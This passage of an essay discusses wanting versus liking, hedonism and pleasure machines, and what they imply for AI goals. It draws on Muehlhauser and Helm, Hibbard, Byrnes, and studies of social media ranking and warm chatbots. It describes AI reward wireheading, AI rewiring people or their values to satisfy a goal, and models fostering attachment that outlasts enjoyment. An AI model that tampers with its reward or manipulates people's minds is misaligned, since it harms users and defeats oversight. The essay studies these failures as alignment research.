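Another commenter, tyrsius, asked what else there could be to want, since everything people pursue brings them pleasure when they get it. ArisKatsaris replied that he would choose an average life in which humanity survives over a century of perfect pleasure after which everyone dies horribly, a choice tyrsius attributed to the great displeasure that the end of humanity would cause. ArisKatsaris then said he would still refuse even if an operation would make him *enjoy* the end of humanity. He argued that humanity's survival pleases people because they value it, not the other way round, but tyrsius thought the order made no difference, since the pleasure was there either way.

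The order does matter. If ArisKatsaris valued humanity only for the pleasure that its survival gives him, he should accept the operation, because he would lose nothing and gain a century of bliss. One reader joked that ArisKatsaris might be giving too much weight to the brief displeasure of agreeing to something abhorrent. The joke is a short version of Silverstein's reply, but someone who cared only about his own pleasure would have no reason to find the deal abhorrent.

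A commenter called Uni made a more careful case for hedonism, arguing that people go for whatever they like the *thought* of, so some present liking lies behind every choice. In response, nshepperd imagined a machine that considers plans, feels pleasure in proportion to the number of paperclips each would produce, and carries out the most pleasing one. Its goal is still to make paperclips. Its designer could have made it tag each plan with a colour and pick the brightest, and nobody would then say that its goal was brightness. Uni's argument therefore describes, at most, how people choose, and leaves open what they are choosing.

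In *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, written a few weeks after Muehlhauser's post, Scott Alexander suggests another connection between pleasure and desire. He proposes that "liking" is how positive reinforcement feels from the inside, and "wanting" is how the motivation to do something feels. Reinforcement makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done, so people usually come to want what they have liked. The two can still differ, because the brain learns to repeat an action in a particular setting. Someone who has enjoyed popcorn at the cinema may crave it there but not at a used-car dealership. Occasional rewards can keep a gambler at a slot machine that he mostly hates. A small immediate drawback can also keep a person reading a book of jokes when they know they would enjoy a great novel more, since the novel takes a few pages to become interesting.

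Alexander warned that formal research does not take this view and treats wanting and liking as two systems that evolved separately. The salt rats are a problem for his view, because the lever attracted them before anything had reinforced an interest in salt. If he is right about most desires, pleasure is part of how people acquired them, but that does not make pleasure their aim. For example, a child who first read books to win praise may grow up to care about books.

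### What a value hedonist can still say

None of this affects value hedonism, which is easily confused with psychological hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Jeremy Bentham asserted both in the first two sentences of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*.

One commenter, koning_robot, accepted Muehlhauser's science but drew the opposite conclusion, that we should promote what people like if it differs from what they want. koning_robot argued that nobody can help valuing some of their own mental states, whereas a want is only a proposition about the world that makes a person feel bad when it seems false, and asked why anyone should care whether arbitrary propositions are true. nshepperd replied that there is nothing superstitious about caring for things other than one's own mental states. DaFranker added that he hated the idea of wireheading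 and would go on hating it unless the procedure itself removed the hatred. koning_robot thought this showed only that people's wants differ from what they would like.

More evidence about desire will not refute this position. The evidence from addiction even supports part of it, since it shows that strong wanting can be a poor guide to what is good for someone. But koning_robot's positive argument is weak. If people can't help valuing pleasure, that may be a reason to think pleasure is good, but not that it is the only good.

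Alexander had seen the same problem in 2010, in his post about wireheads. He wrote that someone could seek out a black-market brain surgeon and end up unhappy but desperate to keep the current on. He saw milder versions in himself, such as loving every second of writing a novel but never getting past the second chapter. Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, so they would conclude that a man who neglects his family to work long hours for an iPhone values the phone more. Alexander thought the man might well enjoy his family more but be less motivated to spend time with them.

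In making this case, Alexander confused two meanings of "utility", as he agreed when a reader pointed it out. In decision theory it means a ranking of options that fits a person's choices, and in utilitarian ethics it means pleasure or good. Hedonistic utilitarians never claimed that people's choices measure what is good for them, so the gap between wanting and liking doesn't count against their view.

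Two other readers of that post knew the research on happiness but responded to it differently, which showed how little the facts settle the question. One summed up the research as favouring long walks, meditation and giving to charity over stressful careers and raising children. That reader would rather get what they wanted than what would make them happy. The other had started taking long walks and had stopped caring much about a career.

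Philosophers who use the machine against value hedonism need a way to get from what people care about to what is good. Buscicchi points out that the second doesn't logically follow from the first, since most people value wealth but those who don't aren't necessarily mistaken. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, namely that so many people care about reality because it is good for them. The surveys weaken that inference by supplying other explanations, such as status quo bias and worry about one's dependents.

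Hedonists still have to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that a life inside the machine is as good for the person living it as a real life with the same experiences. Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, asks us to compare a person who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and loves her friends with another who has exactly the same experiences inside a machine. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the first life seems better because it does more for the rest of the world, and that this is a moral judgement about the life, not about how well it goes for her.

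The same thought gives a hedonist who cares about everyone's pleasure a good reason to refuse Muehlhauser's machine, since nobody can help others from deep space. If everyone could have a machine, that reason would disappear. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, tested almost exactly this case at a Chinese university. She described a future in which every sentient being receives constant, heroin-like pleasure without a virtual world, and asked whether people should want to bring it about. Only 5.3% said yes, and a hedonist has to explain away nearly all of the other answers. Buscicchi suggests that some of these people may have imagined boredom, which the machine rules out, or recoiled from the likeness to heroin.

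## What follows for an AI told to maximize pleasure

Muehlhauser concludes that programming an AI to maximize pleasure would not make it good for humanity. People use "wireheading" for two ways such an AI could go wrong, and his argument concerns only one.

Many AI systems learn by trying to maximize a numerical reward, and a clever enough system might find it easier to seize control of the number than to do the work its builders meant to reward. This is called wireheading, and it could happen even if the work had nothing to do with pleasure.

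An AI told to maximize people's pleasure could also wirehead them, since stimulating their brains may be the most efficient way to give them pleasure. This is the failure Muehlhauser had in mind, in which the AI follows its instructions faithfully and the instructions are at fault.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) address self-tampering in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a book chapter that expands the June argument. They assume that a superintelligent AI's goals will refer to the state of the world rather than to a reward it receives. Such an AI would gain nothing by faking success, so if its goal were human pleasure, it would produce actual pleasure in humans.

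### Human happiness as a goal

One early reader of the post wondered who held the view Muehlhauser was attacking. The closest published proposal came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed that engineers build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then wire the result into more intelligent machines as a basic emotion, so that human happiness rewarded the machines and unhappiness punished them. Hibbard saw that a machine maximizing *average* happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. He wanted the machines to follow the example of a mother, who gives most of her energy to the child who needs it most.

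In a May 2003 email exchange, Yudkowsky objected that a euphoria drug would satisfy Hibbard's goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He later quoted Hibbard's idea as a cautionary example in *Magical Categories*. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) called it absurd to think that people could tell a human being from a doll better than a superintelligent machine could.

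The drug is a harder problem, because a drugged person is a real person who really feels happy. Hibbard's 2005 version of the goal was therefore long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. He cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's paradox of hedonism, that people who strive for pleasure do not find happiness. He also suggested that the machines should keep counting anyone who died as maximally unhappy, so that they could never score better by killing miserable people.

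Seven years later he gave the idea up. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admits that an AI with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. The two kinds of wireheading overlap here, because if a machine's reward depends on people's satisfaction, then people are part of its reward mechanism and altering them tampers with it. Hibbard treats his mistake as an example of a general problem with reward-driven learning.

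Even Hibbard was not quite Muehlhauser's target, because he proposed maximizing happiness, with safeguards, and by 2005 had explicitly moved away from immediate pleasure. But his safeguards did not make the proposal work, and the flaw he found in it also applies to simpler versions.

### Three goals taken literally

Muehlhauser and Helm ask the reader to imagine an all-powerful genie that will enforce any moral theory it is given, exactly as worded, throughout the universe. They think a superintelligent AI would be similarly powerful and literal, and they try out several goals on the genie.

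Suppose the programmers define pleasure by its neuroscience. Berridge and his colleague Wayne Aldridge describe pleasure as a "gloss" that the brain's hedonic hotspots add to sensations, which are not pleasant in themselves. The AI could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to put the maximum gloss on everything people sense. Or it could save effort by rebuilding their brains so that one easily supplied experience, such as lying motionless on the ground, gets all the gloss.

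This is the pleasure machine again, except that nobody can refuse it. Muehlhauser and Helm expect readers to recoil, and they conclude that the reaction "suggests that pleasure is not the only thing we value". That is the same appeal to intuition as in June, and a determined hedonist can resist it in the same way, since the people in the scenario feel great pleasure.

Suppose the programmers count any reward signal as pleasure, whether it occurs in the brain's dopamine system or in software. The AI could then fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its signal to the highest number it can. A hedonist can reject this outcome without giving up hedonism, because a high number in a computer need not feel like anything.

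Telling an AI to maximize dopamine is no better. If dopamine drives "wanting" and not "liking", the AI might fill the world with craving and very little enjoyment. Muehlhauser and Helm don't make this point, but it may be the most useful lesson for an AI designer in Berridge's research, because even someone who thinks pleasure is the only good needs to know which brain signal is pleasure.

(Telling the AI to minimize suffering instead would be worse. The surest way to do that is to kill everyone painlessly.)

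Muehlhauser and Helm then give the AI the goal of satisfying human desires, meaning that what people desire actually happens. Building a utopia to suit everyone would be hard, because a person's desires often conflict with each other and with other people's. The AI could satisfy every desire more easily by rewiring everyone to desire nothing except lying on the ground, and then letting them lie there. They quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned of an AI that fulfils our values "by changing our values".

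One reader feared that people would just replace "maximize pleasure" with "maximize the neural signs of wanting". Taken literally, the new goal would have an AI produce as much craving as possible, which few people would defend. Anyone who proposed it would more likely mean that an AI should give people what they want, but the rewiring case shows that this goal can fail in the same way as maximizing pleasure. Pleasure and desire both depend on the state of a brain, and a powerful enough AI could put the brain into whatever state is easiest to satisfy.

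An essay on the website Reducing Suffering defends preference satisfaction against objections of this kind. Critics usually object that a proposed goal would lead to a result nobody wants, but the essay argues that an AI that satisfies preferences would not bring about such a result. By this reasoning, the AI would not rewire people to enjoy lying on the ground, since hardly anyone now wants that.

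Whether that protects people depends on which desires the AI counts. If it counts only the desires people have now, rewiring would frustrate nearly all of them. If it also counts desires it creates, billions of new, easily satisfied desires could outweigh the original objection. Muehlhauser and Helm's example is a good reason not to count the new desires, but it is not an argument against an AI that serves only the desires people already have.

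### What people would want on reflection

An AI that served only present desires would have other faults. It would help an addict get his drug, and it would hold humanity to the values people had when it was switched on. It would also have trouble finding out what those values were. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which Petter Johansson and colleagues showed men two photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenters then sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected. Very few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they had preferred the face they had actually rejected.

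People also have desires they would rather not have, like Muehlhauser's desire for salty food. He and Helm therefore recommend, as he had in his September 2011 interview, that an AI follow people's ideal preferences. Yudkowsky had proposed a version of this in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition". Muehlhauser and Helm hope that reflection would make people's values simpler, less contradictory, and more alike. Two believers in different gods, for example, might agree more if they both learned that neither god exists.

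They admit that no one knows how to do most of this. They ask which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to extrapolate, and how far those values would converge. They also ask whether a computer could carry out the process without doing unacceptable harm, and whether an AI would keep the resulting values as it improved itself.

Their one concrete suggestion is to start from the brain's "model-based" system, which weighs actions by their expected results. They think it may contain a fairly consistent set of values that cruder systems, such as the one behind habits, often overrule. Cravings would presumably count among these cruder influences too. If so, an AI would have to filter out such impulses to discover what people really value. A year earlier, in June 2011, Muehlhauser had used the same dopamine-driven "wanting" as his best evidence that people desire more than pleasure.

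The chapter also comes close to stating a premise missing from the June post, that an AI should promote what people want. Muehlhauser and Helm judge each moral theory by whether a machine that put it into practice would create "a universe we truly want".

A value hedonist would dispute this test. On this view, a universe full of bliss could be the best one even if nobody alive today wants it, much as abolishing slavery was right whatever slaveholders wanted. A defender of ideal preferences can reply that slaveholders would have changed their minds if they had been better informed and had reflected properly. Perhaps everyone who did so would become a hedonist, in which case both sides would build the same AI. They disagree about what to build only if well-informed, thoughtful people would still care about things other than pleasure, and the hedonist must then say that those people are mistaken.

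One can also accept the premise without any theory of what is good. People disagree about what is good, a superintelligent AI would affect all of them, and it seems fairer to follow what they would want than to impose one contested doctrine. I find this the more persuasive defence, but hedonists can fairly object that animals also feel pleasure and pain and have no considered opinions for an AI to consult.

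### Getting a goal into a learning system

Hibbard thought machine learning would solve much of the problem. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he agrees that hedonistic utilitarianism is a poor summary of human values, and adds that any summary a person could write down would be inaccurate. He compares this with language, where programs that learned from real usage had outperformed rules written by linguists. He argues that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would be clever enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser replies that "capability does not imply motivation". Language models have since learned a great deal about human values from text, as Hibbard would have expected, but a machine can know what people value and still pursue something else.

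Muehlhauser's post is about choosing a good goal for an AI. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, separates that problem from inner alignment, the problem of making sure that the AI actually pursues the goal. He thought the salt-depleted rats might offer a clue to inner alignment because they sought salt the first time they needed it, so evolution had somehow given them the goal in advance.

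A rat learns about the lever with the part of its brain that models the world, but its appetite for salt comes from inborn circuits, and genes cannot give those circuits information about a laboratory lever. Byrnes's favourite explanation of how the two connect was a go-between that learns which patterns of activity in the world model usually precede a taste of salt. When the sight of the lever triggers those patterns, the go-between signals the inborn circuits, which reward the thought if the body is short of salt. He suggested that an AI might have a similar module that would read its internal states and reward it for thinking about the right things, but he did not know whether this was a good idea.

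Byrnes later corrected parts of the anatomy and his account of why the rats nibbled the lever, then marked the post as deprecated. In its 2024 replacement, *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, he places the inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem and calls them the Steering Subsystem. These circuits receive a general forecast of how well things are going, which the rat learns from experience and can extend far into the future. They also receive narrow bodily forecasts, such as that salt is about to arrive, which fade after a delay of even a few seconds.

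This would explain why the salt rats changed their behaviour at once, while thirsty rats had to learn that sugar-water was worth pressing a lever for. The brine had always arrived the instant the salt lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press their lever and then walk over to the drink. In a related experiment, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but did not open the flap in front of the food.

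Byrnes cautions that this evidence is limited, because the salt rats might have been slightly short of salt earlier in their lives and generalized from that. In January 2026 he added that some bodily forecasts in humans seem to reach further ahead than he had said. If the channel works only over short periods, as he suggests, it would be a poor model for controlling an AI that plans years ahead. It could also instill the pursuit of pleasure as easily as a better goal.

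### Systems trained on people's choices

Developers do not tell present AI systems to maximize pleasure. They train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and social media companies rank posts by predicting what users will watch, share or answer. The difference between wanting and liking raises another worry about these systems, for hedonists as much as for anyone else, because people's choices may reflect what attracts them rather than what they enjoy or approve of.

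In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested Twitter's ranking algorithm on 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like these. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but users in this study rated its choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower.

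The study is only indirect evidence about wanting and liking, because it compares what people do with what they say they want, and neither measures pleasure. It also shows that asking people what they want does not reliably reveal their ideal preferences. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the selection became less hostile, but mainly because it included fewer tweets from political opponents and fewer attacks on users' own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

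*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether wanting and liking diverge when people talk to a friendly AI. The researchers altered the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to adjust its manner on a scale from cold and formal at −1 to warm and eager for a relationship at +1. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings on this scale. The participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

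In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm models and slowly came to like the cold ones. Yet the warm models left people about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. By the end, people who had talked to warm models were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to cold ones.

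Kirk and colleagues also classified individuals by whether their attachment to the AI and their liking for it rose or fell, and found that 23% became more attached while liking it less. Chance fluctuations alone would put a good many people into each of the four possible categories, so the comparison between the randomized groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. For people who talked to a warm model about personal matters, the figure was one in 11.

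Sadness at the end of a conversation is not quite "wanting" in Berridge's sense. People can be sad to lose something because they enjoy it, and much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Although 44% did so, participants overall were no more likely to say goodbye to a warm model than to a cold one. The warm models were also still more engaging than the cold ones in the last session. The trial is good evidence that attachment can grow while enjoyment fades, which is milder than craving without pleasure.

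Developers usually collect the ratings they use for training after a single conversation, when a warm model's advantage is greatest. Kirk and colleagues argue that such ratings overestimate how much people will like the model later. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of about 0.3 on their dial, and people became most attached at 0.5. They did not train a model on ratings or engagement, so they have not shown that such training caused the rise.
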